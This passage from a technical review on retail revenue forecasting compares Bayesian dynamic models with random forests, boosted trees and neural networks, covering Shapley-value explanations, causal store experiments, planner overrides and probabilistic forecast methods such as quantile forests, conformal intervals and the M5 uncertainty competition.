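The 2021 claim is that learning algorithms gain accuracy especially when "time-variation is very limited". A direct test would have to use a learning algorithm and a Bayesian dynamic model to each forecast both stable and changing revenue series. None of these studies does this. Liu and colleagues come closest, but all their series contain a change and they include no Bayesian dynamic model. They also say they know of no public real-world data with enough examples of the three kinds of change.

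Evidence from turbulent periods partly contradicts the claim. One study that Yanchenko and colleagues cite for it, by Chu and Zhang, found that the neural network trained on adjusted sales had its largest lead over ARIMA in 1999, the year when growth changed most. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found machine learning particularly useful during the pandemic, but the gains varied greatly by series, and for retail trade a no-change forecast did about as well. They also cite earlier findings that models with many predictors may help only in times of turmoil.

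The unemployment test in *4Cast Lab* supports the same conclusion. Its test period contained an abrupt break, presumably the jump in unemployment in spring 2020. Linear models did best in validation on the earlier data at all four horizons, but were 9% to 35% worse than the random walk in the test period. Tree-based methods beat the random walk by up to 19% at 3 to 12 months ahead, but barely beat it one month ahead.

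A narrower claim is easier to defend, namely that an algorithm will do badly after a lasting shift if it learns from levels, gives old and new data equal weight and no one corrects it. Huang, Fildes and Soopramanien (2019), in *Forecasting retailer product sales in the presence of structural change*, used data from a large American retailer and found that methods allowing for changes in the effects of prices and promotions forecast product sales better than conventional methods that ignore them. That supports letting effects change, which a DLM does by design and a learning algorithm can do if its developer builds it in.

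## What each kind of model can explain

A manager who asks for an interpretable forecast may want to see how the model turns its inputs into a number, to learn why next month's forecast for soup is so high, to find out what would happen if she cancelled the discount, or to correct the model when she knows something that is missing from the data. The word "interpretable" doesn't specify which of these she wants, and a model can serve one request well and another badly, so the 2021 claim that learning algorithms are "challenging to interpret" has to be checked for each of the four. In *Towards Trustworthy AI in Demand Planning*, Zhu, Christensen and colleagues reviewed the existing definitions of explainability and still proposed a separate one for supply chains.

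### How the model works

A DLM forecast is a sum of effects, so anyone can check it by hand. The grocery team's model uses a log scale, so each effect can be read as a percentage change.

Sharing information between series makes the coefficients harder to interpret. Suppose the chain-wide effect of a price cut is 0.004 per percentage point. A store group's coefficient multiplies that effect, so a coefficient of 0.5 gives the group an effect of 0.002. If customers elsewhere lose interest and the chain-wide estimate falls to 0.002, the group's coefficient has to rise to 1 to keep its own effect at 0.002. An analyst looking only at the coefficient would think the group's customers had become twice as responsive, when they had not changed. The chain also has up to 2,700 discount coefficients (three kinds of discount for each of 900 pairs of category and store group), and they all change every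 week. That is too many to read, so managers depend on summaries with either family of models.

A single decision tree is at least as easy to follow as a DLM, but a random forest averages 500 of them. A forest is usually summarized by variable importance, which adds up how much the cuts on each predictor reduce the variance of revenue. In the earlier example, where revenue is 100 in an ordinary week, 106 with a promotion, 110 with a holiday and 124 with both, cutting on holiday first removes 63% of the variance, so holiday gets 63% of the importance. A tree that cut on promotion first would make the same forecasts, but holiday would get 68% of the importance.

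Importance also has no sign, so a promotion that lowered revenue could score as high as one that raised it. It measures how useful a predictor is for forecasting, which may matter little to a manager. For example, Kureljusic and Reisch's forest relied almost entirely on the previous year's revenue, which does not help a finance director who wants to know what drives revenue.

Some neural networks produce weights of this kind as part of the forecast, which is partly why Würfel and colleagues chose the Temporal Fusion Transformer for their advertising study. Its variable-selection weights show how much the network uses each input, and its attention weights show how much it uses each past day. Among the past inputs, the publisher's own revenue had the most weight, followed by the day of the week and the average revenue of publishers covering the same subject. Attention peaked every seven days.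 Among the fixed characteristics, the publisher's identity outweighed its country and subject, which suggests that some of what the network learned is specific to individual publishers.

The transformer's weights describe inputs that may have added little accuracy. N-BEATS, a network that used only past revenue, had a MAPE of 35.2% at 7 days, 37.1% at 14 and 41.7% at 30, compared with 35.2%, 39.1% and 41.6% for the transformer. The two networks also differ in design, so this comparison is only weak evidence about the value of the extra inputs.

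Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain anything. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights in language-processing networks often had no correlation with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. This could also happen with revenue. If the last two Mondays both brought in 100 dollars, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same average as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. They also showed that the alternative weights do badly on a simple diagnostic test, so the earlier result does not prove attention useless as an explanation.

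Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test for forecasting in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*. They generated artificial series from a known formula, so they knew how much each input mattered. The Temporal Fusion Transformer forecast these series as accurately as an ordinary transformer, but its importance weights did not resemble the true ones, and it gave some weight to two inputs that were pure noise. The comparison is a little unfair, because the team defined true importance with Shapley values, which the network's weights were not designed to match. Even so, the weight on noise was an error, and it shows that importance weights can be misleading even when the forecasts are accurate.

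### Why this forecast is high

With a DLM, the manager can read the same list of terms for a single week. Yanchenko and colleagues plotted the combined contribution of the three discount measures over the test year. For sugar and sweeteners, it was negative from about week 10 to week 20, which lowered the shared-information model's forecasts and made them more accurate. For baked sweet goods, it was close to zero until week 35. From week 35 to week 50 it was positive, and the model's forecasts were too high. An analyst could trace the error to the discount term and look for the cause there.

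Discounts can make a negative contribution to revenue. If a 20% price cut raises units sold by only 10%, revenue falls by 12%. But a term in the model can also include effects other than the one it is named for. The discount contribution for sugar also showed a strong holiday effect around the week of 15 December. The model had no holiday term, so the discount term probably absorbed some of the effect of the Christmas baking season.

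Correlated predictors cause a similar problem. Suppose price cuts, leaflet placements and special displays always cover the same 20% of items, and together they add 6 thousand dollars. Coefficients of 0.3, 0 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the model can estimate the combined effect but not how much each type of discount contributes. Real discounts overlap less than this, but enough to make the separate coefficients unreliable. Net price also varies mostly with discounts, so in a model that includes both, the discount coefficient is the effect of a discount that leaves the average price paid unchanged, which is not what a manager usually means by a discount.

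Forecasts from learning algorithms are not sums, but Shapley values turn them into sums. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. With $n$ inputs in a set $V$, and $f(S)$ as the forecast when the model has only the inputs in $S$, the Shapley value of input $i$ is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq V\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl(f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr)$$

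In words, add the inputs one at a time in every possible order, record how much the forecast changes when input $i$ arrives, and average the changes. For the week with both a promotion and a holiday, starting from the ordinary week's 100, there are two orders:

| Order | Change from promotion | Change from holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion first | 106 − 100 = 6 | 124 − 106 = 18 |
| Holiday first | 124 − 110 = 14 | 110 − 100 = 10 |
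| Average (Shapley value) | 10 | 14 |

The two values add up to 24, the difference between 100 and 124. Each includes half of the extra 8 that comes from combining a promotion with a holiday. They equal the additive regression's coefficients from the earlier section, so the explanation leaves out the interaction that was the reason for using a tree.

The values depend on the starting point too. *Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (2026), which describes the forecasting library Darts, defines them as contributions that move a forecast away from an average one. If the four kinds of week are equally common, the average forecast is 110. It is 115 for weeks with a promotion and 117 for weeks with a holiday, so the same calculation gives 6 for the promotion and 8 for the holiday. "The promotion added 10" and "the promotion added 6" are then both correct for the same forecast, and a report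 that gives either without its starting point is ambiguous.

The calculation uses only the model's forecasts, not customers' actual behavior, so it reproduces the model's mistakes. Suppose the data contain only two promoted holiday weeks, and both had unusually high revenue by chance, so the tree forecasts 130 for such weeks. The promotion's Shapley value then rises from 10 to 13, even though shoppers respond to promotions as before.

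The values take a lot of computation because the number of subsets doubles with each input, reaching more than a million with 20 inputs. Most models also can't run with an input missing, so analysts usually fill the gap with values from other weeks. This can produce impossible combinations, such as a Christmas week with July's ice cream discounts.

Pretrained forecasters avoid the second problem because they accept any length of history and any set of predictors. In *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) used this flexibility to explain forecasts of electricity demand in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. They grouped the inputs into four stretches of past demand and three predictors, so each explanation needed 128 model runs. Each explanation took about 5 seconds with Chronos-2, the successor to Chronos,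 and 367 seconds with TabPFN-TS, a pretrained model for tables adapted to time series. At those speeds, explaining one forecast for each of the grocer's 900 series would take 77 minutes with Chronos-2 and nearly four days with TabPFN-TS.

Their explanations did answer the manager's question. On 7 January, the first working day after a public holiday, Chronos-2 forecast too little demand. The holiday input had correctly raised the forecast, but the previous day's low demand had pulled it down. The yearly averages were less informative. Past demand had 89% of the importance and the three predictors only 11%, yet leaving those predictors out raised the error by 37%. An annual average hides that predictors matter a great deal on a few days. A retailer who judged holidays or promotions by their average importance could underestimate them in the same way.

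How the forecaster enters a predictor matters as well. In *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026) gave four pretrained forecasters the same calendar information in seven formats, using nine hourly data sets on energy, transport, traffic and water. One of the models, TiRex-2, had a holiday error (MASE) of 2.16 with no calendar information and 2.26 with a separate column for each hour and weekday plus a holiday flag. The error was 1.23 with a single column containing the average past value for that hour and weekday, and holidays counted as Sundays. A small Shapley value for a holiday can therefore mean that the network cannot use the input in that format, even though holidays matter a lot.

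### What happens if the discount changes

Either kind of model can produce a forecast for a different plan if the analyst changes the planned discount and runs the model again. In the promotion example, cancelling the promotion lowers the tree's forecast by 14 in a holiday week, from 124 to 110, but by only 6 in an ordinary week. A manager who used the Shapley value of 10 would underestimate the loss in the holiday week. An additive DLM would give 10 in both weeks unless the modeller had thought to include the interaction, so a tree can do better at this task.

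The manager, however, wants to know how customers would respond to a discount. Suppose a grocer discounts barbecue sauce only on hot weekends. Revenue is 100 on cool weekends and would be 115 on hot ones without the discount, which adds 5 to make 120. A model that omits temperature will estimate the discount's effect as 20. Its forecasts will be accurate as long as the grocer discounts only on hot weekends, but on the first discounted cool weekend it will forecast 120 and revenue will be 105. A DLM coefficient, a random forest and a Shapley value all have the same problem. A DLM would start to lower its estimate after the miss, but by then the grocer has already paid for the discount.

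Würfel and colleagues concluded that publishers should work on reducing bounces (visits that end after one page), and that using photo galleries to inflate page views does little for revenue. They based this on their model's weights, which were highest for the number of bounces and lowest for page views among the traffic measures. The advice may be sound, but the weights are not evidence for it, because they don't show whether more bounces go with higher or lower revenue, and no publisher changed its bounces as an experiment. A popular story brings more visits, more bounces and more revenue, so the number of bounces can help forecast revenue even if each bounce earns almost nothing.

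In their grocery study, Yanchenko and colleagues took more care with a similar question when they asked whether discounts in one category affect revenue in another. Among 40 categories, the raw data contained many strong correlations between one category's revenue and another's discounts, but most were spurious. For example, hot chocolate sells well in winter, when ice cream is rarely discounted, so hot chocolate revenue and ice cream discounts are correlated even if no shopper connects the two products. The team therefore replaced revenue with the errors of their 12-week forecasts, which already accounted for trend, season and the category's own discounts. Many of the apparent relationships disappeared.

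One remaining correlation, weak but positive, linked discounts on cold cereal with organic milk. The models tended to forecast too little milk revenue when more cereal was discounted, which makes sense because people eat the two together. Adding the cereal discount to the milk models lowered the 12-week MAPE in 6 of the 9 store groups and left it about the same in the other 3.

Comparing one category's forecast errors with another's discounts is a good way to find candidate links, but it cannot confirm them. Forty categories give 1,560 such pairings. Over 52 weeks, two unrelated series typically have a correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative, so some of the 1,560 will be much larger by chance. The team also measured the improvement in milk forecasts on the same year of data in which they had found the link. The same comparison can be made with any forecasting model, not only a DLM,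 because they all produce errors.

Tierney, Hellmayr and colleagues (2023), in *Multivariate Bayesian dynamic modeling for causal prediction*, show what a causal answer requires. A supermarket company changed the way it stocked fresh produce in 16 Tennessee stores and left 43 others in the state as they were. The analysis had four steps:

1. Fit a multivariate DLM to a year of weekly produce revenue from before the change, using the common movements of the 43 control stores to predict the 16 treated ones.
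2. Stop updating the model when the change begins.
3. Forecast what the treated stores would have taken in without the change, using the control stores' actual revenue in the later weeks.
4. Subtract the forecast from what the treated stores really took in.

The result is causal only if the relationship between the two groups of stores would have stayed the same without the change, the change did not affect the control stores, and the treated stores did not react before it began. The first assumption is the most doubtful. The training year ran from February 2020 to January 2021, the first year of the pandemic, and the control stores were in a different part of the state. A snowstorm in February 2021 cut revenue at most of the control stores but missed the treated ones. The storm came during the eight-week changeover, which the analysis left out. If it had come a few weeks later, the forecast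 for the treated stores would have been too low, and the new stocking method would have looked better than it was.

Over the 16 weeks after the changeover, the estimated gain was about 2.5%, with a 95% interval that included zero. The estimate depended on how many common movements the model used. With one, the gain was about 5%, with an interval of 3.4% to 7.0%, which an analyst using only that model would have reported as a clear success. With more, the gain was 1% or 2%, and zero could not be ruled out. Tierney and colleagues could not tell from the past data whether to use one common movement or two, so they averaged the models, weighting each by how well it had forecast the training year.

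Correlation between the stores matters just as much. Suppose the estimate for each of the 16 stores has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 2, but a correlation of only 0.1 between stores raises it to 3.2. Methods that treat the stores as independent understate this uncertainty, so the gains they show can be only noise. When the company extended the change to four more regions, allowing for the correlation more than doubled the width of the interval in Dallas, which had very few control stores.

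This study's causal conclusions depend on the control stores and the assumptions, so a learning algorithm could also have supplied the forecast in step 3. The dynamic model added an estimate of how the stores' errors move together. The study compared it with three existing methods for measuring effects, none of them a forest or a neural network. In their work on the grocery models, Yanchenko and colleagues left causal questions about discounts open and suggested real-time experiments as a next step.

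### Correcting the model

Dynamic models have their clearest advantage here, because a user can intervene on a named quantity such as the level of soup sales. A forest or a neural network has no such quantity, so the user can instead overwrite the published forecast, correct an input such as the planned promotion, or retrain on amended data.

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) tested whether people use this power well. The participants were 230 online workers, most of them with or seeking jobs in management or sales. They reviewed 14-day forecasts of food sales from the M5 data and earned a bonus for improving them. The forecasts came from Prophet, which adds up a level, a weekly cycle, a yearly cycle and the effects of events, much as a DLM does. A third had only the forecast, a third could also see its components, and a third could edit the components.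 An error of 1.07 in the table means that the adjusted forecasts were 7% less accurate than Prophet's own.

| Version | Forecasts adjusted | Error relative to Prophet's | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | 1.07 | 5.13 |
| Components visible | 78% | 1.05 | 4.74 |
| Components editable | 62% | 1.08 | 4.31 |

Adjustments made the forecasts worse on average in all three groups, and the differences in accuracy between the groups were not significant. Participants who could see the components made smaller changes overall. Those who could edit them had the most variable results, were the least satisfied and rated their own understanding lowest. These results are unfavorable for DLMs, which offer editable components.

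It is not a fair test of intervention, though, because the participants had only a short introduction and none of the private product knowledge that intervention is meant to add. They also improved the forecasts most for a product that Prophet forecast badly. Other evidence is more favorable to components. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) reviews studies in which people forecast better when they handled a series one component at a time. In two of these, both case studies, a structured method for adding expert knowledge about events beat both unaided adjustments and the statistical forecast.

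Explanations can also make people's forecasts less accurate. In the human study in *XForecast* (2024), participants drew forecasts for 20 series, first without and then with a written explanation. Explanations that an automatic measure had rated useful improved their accuracy by 5%, and those it had rated not useful reduced it by 11%. The researchers picked the 20 series because their two measures agreed on them, so the figures don't show the effect of an average explanation, but they do show that a bad explanation can reduce accuracy more than a good one improves it.

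Other research suggests that explanations mainly affect how often people intervene. According to the review *Forecasting* (2020), forecasters adjust less when they understand the method or receive a convincing rationale for it. Adjusting less improves accuracy only if the adjustments would have made the forecast worse, as many do. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025) found that planners' downward corrections typically improved forecasts, especially when the corrections were large. But it found only weak evidence that planners were using relevant information the algorithm lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. This weakens the usual argument for letting users intervene, which assumes that they know something useful.

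Planners' corrections also depend on what kind of model they believe produced the forecast. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) report two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that replaced a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. Planners made larger corrections after errors when they believed the forecast came from AI, even when its accuracy was identical. They made smaller corrections as the forecasts improved. A retailer that moves from a DLM to boosted trees may therefore see more overrides at first, whether or not they are warranted.

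Some developers now want software to make the corrections. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes language-model agents that revise a finished forecast through a restricted set of actions, each backed by evidence. This would leave a record of every change, which manual overrides often don't, and would work with any forecasting model. But like a manager's override, the agent's change does not update the model, so next week's forecast may need the same correction.

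## Forecasts as probabilities

The planners in these studies corrected single-number forecasts. Choosing the right number requires knowing both what errors cost and how uncertain revenue is.

Suppose next week's revenue for a category follows a log-normal distribution with a median of 100 thousand dollars, so that its logarithm is normally distributed, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.2. Berry and West list the best forecast under each common measure of error. For MAPE, it is the median of the distribution obtained by dividing the probability density at each value by that value and rescaling so that the total probability is 1.

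| What the forecaster wants to minimise | Best forecast | Formula | Thousand dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage error | Median of the rescaled density | $100\,e^{-\sigma^2}$ | 96.1 |
| Absolute error | Median | 100 | 100.0 |
| Squared error | Mean | $100\,e^{\sigma^2/2}$ | 102.0 |
| Costs, if a shortage costs four times as much as a surplus | 0.8 quantile | $100\,e^{0.84\sigma}$ | 118.3 |

The forecasts move further apart as uncertainty grows. At a log standard deviation of 0.5, the first three are 77.9, 100 and 113.3.

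Only mean forecasts can be summed to give expected total revenue. Twelve weekly forecasts of 96.1, tuned to MAPE, sum to 1,153, but expected revenue for the quarter is 1,224, so a finance director who relied on that sum would budget 6% too little. Iyer and Dabbeeru had the same problem with the pretrained forecaster TimesFM. Its median forecasts summed to well below total sales in M5 because the median for a product that rarely sells is zero, so they used its mean instead.

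### From weeks to a quarter

Weekly percentiles can't be added to get a quarterly percentile. Take 12 independent, normally distributed weeks, each with a standard deviation of 5. The 90th percentile of each week is 6.4 above its mean, and adding the 12 percentiles gives a quarterly figure 76.9 above the mean. But good and bad weeks partly cancel. The standard deviation of the total is 5 × √12, or 17.3, so its 90th percentile is only 22.2 above the mean. A total at least 76.9 above the mean would occur about once in 200,000 quarters.

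Real weeks are rarely independent. In the worked DLM example, all 12 forecasts start from the same uncertain level, and a random step in week 1 affects every later week. With $C$ as the variance of the current level, $W$ as the variance of each weekly step and $v$ as the noise variance, the variance of the 12-week total is:

$$144\,C + (12^2 + 11^2 + \dots + 1^2)\,W + 12\,v$$

With the earlier values of 3.81, 0.95 and 16, the variance is 1,360 and the standard deviation is 36.9. The table shows how far the quarter's 90th percentile is above the mean under each method.

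| Method | Independent weeks | Worked DLM |
|---|---|---|
| Add the 12 weekly percentiles | 76.9 | 78.3 |
| Assume the weeks are independent | 22.2 | 22.6 |
| Use the true dependence | 22.2 | 47.3 |

For the DLM, adding the weekly percentiles gives a margin of error for the twelve-week total that is far too wide, while assuming the weeks are independent gives less than half the margin needed. Even accurate forecast distributions for each of the twelve weeks are not enough to calculate the right margin, because they don't show how revenue in one week depends on revenue in the others.

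Simulating whole paths solves this. The computer draws a revenue figure for next week from the model's forecast distribution, updates the model as if that figure had occurred, and draws the following week. If the worked DLM forecasts 102.4 and the first draw is 108, the level rises to 103.7 and the second draw comes from a distribution centred there. A high first week therefore tends to lead to a high second week. Berry and West drew 5,000 such paths for the next 14 days of sales. The share of paths whose total exceeds a threshold estimates the probability of exceeding it, and the same paths give an estimate of how many days will have no sales. Simulation is especially useful for models of log revenue like the grocery team's, because the distribution of a sum of log-normal weeks has no simple formula.

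### Why standard algorithms return one number

Standard random forests, SVR and most neural networks are trained only to make the error of a single forecast small. They do not estimate how far revenue will be from that forecast. If soup revenue is usually within $2,000 of the fitted value and ice cream revenue within $20,000, the algorithm still returns one number for each.

Applying a single error margin, based on a model's past errors, to every forecast works poorly when some forecasts are much more reliable than others. *Large-scale Uncertainty Estimation and Its Application in Revenue Forecast of SMEs* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), from a team at Ant Financial, notes that revenue is less stable at small firms than at medium-sized ones, so a lender that used the same margin for both would misjudge both.

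Disagreement among the trees of a forest also does not measure the full uncertainty. If three trees have leaf averages of 118, 121 and 127, the average is uncertain by a few thousand dollars, but individual weeks in those leaves might range from 100 to 145. Intervals based only on the disagreement would be much too narrow, as SiRE's were for a similar reason.

### Adding a distribution

Before M5 began, Bojer and Meldgaard predicted that entrants would adapt boosted trees and neural networks to produce intervals, either by changing the loss function or by making the algorithm output a distribution. Forecasters now have several methods of both kinds, and others that don't change the original model.

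A quantile forest grows its trees in the usual way but keeps the individual weeks in each leaf as well as their average. Every past week gets a weight according to how often it shares a leaf with the week being forecast. Suppose five past weeks had revenue of 95, 100, 104, 112 and 130, with weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. An ordinary forest forecasts the weighted mean, 106.1. The quantile forest can also report a median of 104 and a 0.9 quantile of 112. Like an ordinary forest, it can't forecast above the highest revenue in the training data.

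Boosted trees and networks can instead minimise quantile loss. Suppose 8 of 10 outcomes fall below a model's 0.9 quantile. Raising the quantile by 1 reduces the loss by 0.9 for each of the 2 outcomes above it and increases it by 0.1 for each of the 8 below, a net reduction of 1.0. Once 9 outcomes are below, the reduction and the increase are both 0.9, and training stops raising the quantile. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it needs many observations for extreme quantiles. A single grocery series of 104 weeks would have, on average, half an observation below its 0.005 quantile, against 468 for all 900 series pooled. Models trained separately for each quantile can also produce inconsistent forecasts, such as a 0.95 quantile below the 0.9 quantile, which the forecaster then has to sort.

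A network can also output the parameters of a distribution. For a normal distribution it would produce a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and training would minimise:

$$\log\sigma + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If the forecast misses by 10, this loss is 3.61 with a predicted standard deviation of 5, 2.80 with 10 and 3.12 with 20. The loss is higher when the predicted spread is too small or too large, so the network learns to predict a larger spread for the kinds of week in which it makes larger errors. DeepAR, the recurrent network that came third in the earlier comparison on software companies, works this way. It draws next week's figure from its predicted distribution, uses the draw as an input for the following week and repeats, so it produces whole paths, as the Bayesian models do.

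Training several networks from different random starts and combining their forecasts accounts for some of the uncertainty about the model. Suppose three networks forecast means of 96, 100 and 104, each with a standard deviation of 5. The variance of their combined distribution is 25 plus 10.7 for the disagreement between their means, which gives a standard deviation of 6.0. However, networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, and the variance between their means does not include that shared error.

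Conformal calibration leaves the original model alone and builds intervals from its errors:

1. Forecast 99 past periods that the model did not train on, and record the absolute errors.
2. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest.
3. Add and subtract that amount from the new forecast to get a 90% interval.

If the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of 100 errors, it falls within the interval 90% of the time, even if the model is poor and the noise has an unusual distribution. The method works just as well for a DLM.

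But the ranking argument fails when revenue starts to behave differently. Suppose past errors were normal with a standard deviation of 4, which gives a 90% interval of about ±6.6. If the standard deviation doubles, the interval will contain only 59% of outcomes until enough new errors have entered the sample. A forecaster can give recent errors more weight or widen the interval after each miss, but must then choose how quickly to forget old errors, as with a discount factor. Errors from long-horizon forecasts also overlap, so a year of weekly forecasts made 12 weeks ahead gives about 52 errors but little more information than four or five separate quarters.

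Some pretrained forecasters return quantiles without any of this work, including Chronos-Bolt and Timestral, which returns 21 for each period. These quantiles aren't necessarily reliable. When Iyer and Dabbeeru gave Timestral the retailer's plan and a 52-week horizon, the forecasts they built from its quantiles came to between 1.4 and 18.7 times actual sales for the year. They tested coverage only for the two tuned models and their average, so the study doesn't show how good the quantiles from Chronos-Bolt or TimesFM were.

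### The M5 uncertainty competition

The second M5 contest is the largest public test of these methods on retail data. The organisers scored forecasts of nine quantiles for each series, using quantile loss divided by the series' average one-step change. According to *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025), many of the best teams used gradient boosting to forecast the quantiles.

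*A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* gives the scores of the leading entries. The winner had a loss of 0.154, the runner-up 0.159, and the sixth-placed entry, a state-space model, 0.162, about 5% above the winner. The state-space model beat all six of the organisers' benchmarks, including exponential smoothing and ARIMA, at every level and every quantile. It was third by average rank, with no significant difference from the teams in second and fourth place. Boosting did well, but a model from the DLM's broad family was close behind. This is little evidence of how well linked DLMs with planned discounts would forecast.

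The ranking also depends on the score. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* used two standard scores to re-evaluate the 50 entries whose forecasts the organisers published. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability density a forecast gave to the actual outcome. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is twice the average quantile loss over all levels. Log loss favoured teams with wider distributions, and CRPS favoured those with narrower ones.

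To see why, suppose outcomes are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and two forecasters have the right mean but the wrong spread. The table shows how much higher each forecaster's average loss is than a perfect forecast's.

| Stated standard deviation | Extra log loss | Extra CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.046 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.092 |

The overconfident forecaster scores much worse under log loss, and the overcautious one scores much worse under CRPS. Both scores are lowest for the true distribution, but no contestant knows it. M5's official measure averaged quantile losses, so it resembles CRPS and probably favored narrow forecasts more than log loss would have. A retailer worried about rare shortfalls might prefer the log loss ranking.

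*Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) uses the M5 formula but gives every series equal weight and scores only the 10th and 90th percentiles. M5 also required forecasts at more extreme percentiles, so a method that does well on this measure might still do poorly there.

### Revenue of small businesses

Zhang and colleagues adapted boosted trees to produce probabilistic revenue forecasts for Ant Financial, which sets credit limits for small and medium-sized businesses. The company wants to know each business's revenue over the next six months and how far to trust the estimate. Their method models the logarithm of revenue with two sets of trees, one for its mean and one for the logarithm of its standard deviation. The next tree in the second set raises the predicted standard deviation for similar firms when a firm's actual figure is two standard deviations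 from the forecast, and lowers it when the figure is only half a standard deviation away.

They trained on 10 million cases from 2018 with 215 predictors, and tested on cases from January to May 2019. The table shows the average results over the five test months.

| Method | MAPE | Forecasts within 30% of actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of trees | 28.7% | 73.9% |
| XGBoost | 29.5% | 71.5% |
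| Standard gradient boosting | 30.4% | 72.0% |

Adding a distribution therefore did not reduce accuracy. The predicted spread also helped show which forecasts were reliable. Among the half of firms that the model was most certain about, more than 90% of forecasts were within 30% of actual revenue, which implies a rate below 60% for the other half. A lender could rely on the forecasts for the first group and set lower limits for the second.

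A predictor can improve a forecast distribution without improving the point forecast. Adding the variance of each firm's revenue over the past 3, 6 and 12 months clearly improved the distributions but barely changed point accuracy. Past volatility shows that revenue will be hard to forecast, but not whether it will be high or low.

The study shows that the model can sort firms by uncertainty, but not that its probabilities are right, since halving every stated standard deviation would leave the sorting unchanged. Revenue for a firm with a log standard deviation of 0.18 should fall within 30% of its forecast about 90% of the time, so comparing stated spreads with actual hit rates would have been an easy check. The training outcomes may also overlap the test period. If the months are the dates of the forecasts, the outcomes for the last training cases run into the first half of 2019, so a lender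 in January 2019 could not have trained on them.

### Ranges built from past errors

Iyer and Dabbeeru used the conformal approach to build their ranges. For each model, they scaled the errors from earlier test windows to each series and placed them around the new forecasts. The table shows how many outcomes fell inside the 80% ranges, averaged over the nine data sets.

| Level | State-carrying network | LightGBM | Average of the two |
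|---|---|---|---|
| Single item in a single store | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Item across all stores | 71% | 70% | 71% |
| Store | 65% | 68% | 66% |
| Total | 75% | 81% | 80% |

The ranges were accurate for single items in single stores, where each window supplies thousands of errors. They were much too narrow for whole stores, which is closer to the level at which the grocery chain forecasts revenue. An error that affects a whole store, such as a misjudged holiday, appears only a few times in the earlier windows, so it is hard to estimate from them how large the next one might be. For the total, the ranges were accurate on average but not in each data set. LightGBM's 80% ranges covered between 62% and 98% of outcomes, depending on the data set, with only three to five windows to score in each.

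A forecast range can also have good coverage while percentiles within it are inaccurate. For single items in single stores, only 82% of outcomes fell below the 90th percentile of the averaged forecast. A store that stocked up to that level could run short in as many as 18% of periods instead of 10%.

The ranges were worst at forecasting whether an item would sell at all. This was measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The averaged forecast scored 0.190, worse than the 0.138 from using each item's share of periods without sales over the previous year. On M5 it scored 0.331, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Errors from a point forecast are a poor guide to a yes-or-no event, so a retailer who needs that probability should model it directly.

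The distributions had some value for decisions. In a simulation where each unit short cost four times as much as each unit left over, the authors ordered the 0.8 quantile of forecast demand for every item and store. Ordering from the averaged forecast cost less than ordering from LightGBM on six of the nine data sets, but the difference was never more than 4%.

### Bayesian count models

Berry and West model the probability of no sale directly. Their dynamic count mixture model has two parts, each with its own state vector. One gives the probability $\pi_t$ that an item sells at all on day $t$, and the other gives the number sold if it does:

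$$y_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } 1-\pi_t\\ 1 + x_t,\ \ x_t \sim \text{Poisson}(\mu_t) & \text{with probability } \pi_t\end{cases}$$

One spaghetti product in their study sold 0.9 packets a day on average and none on 52% of days. A $\pi_t$ of 0.48 and a $\mu_t$ of 0.9 reproduce both figures and give a 3% chance of selling four or more packets in a day. Price and the day of the week can change both $\pi_t$ and $\mu_t$.

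Over a year of testing, this product's 50% intervals contained about 57% of outcomes one day ahead, so they were slightly too wide. The forecast probabilities of a sale ranged from 30% to 80% and closely matched how often sales happened. The model did worse on the store's best-selling spaghetti, which had median sales of 9 a day and occasional spikes above 40. The spaghetti's intervals were too narrow at every horizon because a Poisson distribution gives such spikes little probability.

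The remedy was a random effect, an independent daily shock to the sales rate. Its size was set using the first year of data, which made the variance of the shock four times the model's existing uncertainty about the logarithm of the rate. In the second year, coverage was much closer to the stated levels. The original model was overconfident even though it was fully Bayesian, because Bayes' rule accounts for uncertainty about the quantities in a model but not for features the model lacks. The fault was found by comparing intervals with outcomes, as a machine-learning team would do.

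Scoring the distribution can also reveal gains that don't show up when scoring a point forecast. Sharing day-of-week effects between products lowered the ranked probability score, a version of CRPS for counts, by 3% to 11% for four products. For one of them, which sold on fewer than 10% of days, the median forecast was always zero with or without sharing, so the absolute error did not change, but the ranked probability score fell by 3%. Here too, Berry and West chose the best settings after seeing the test results.

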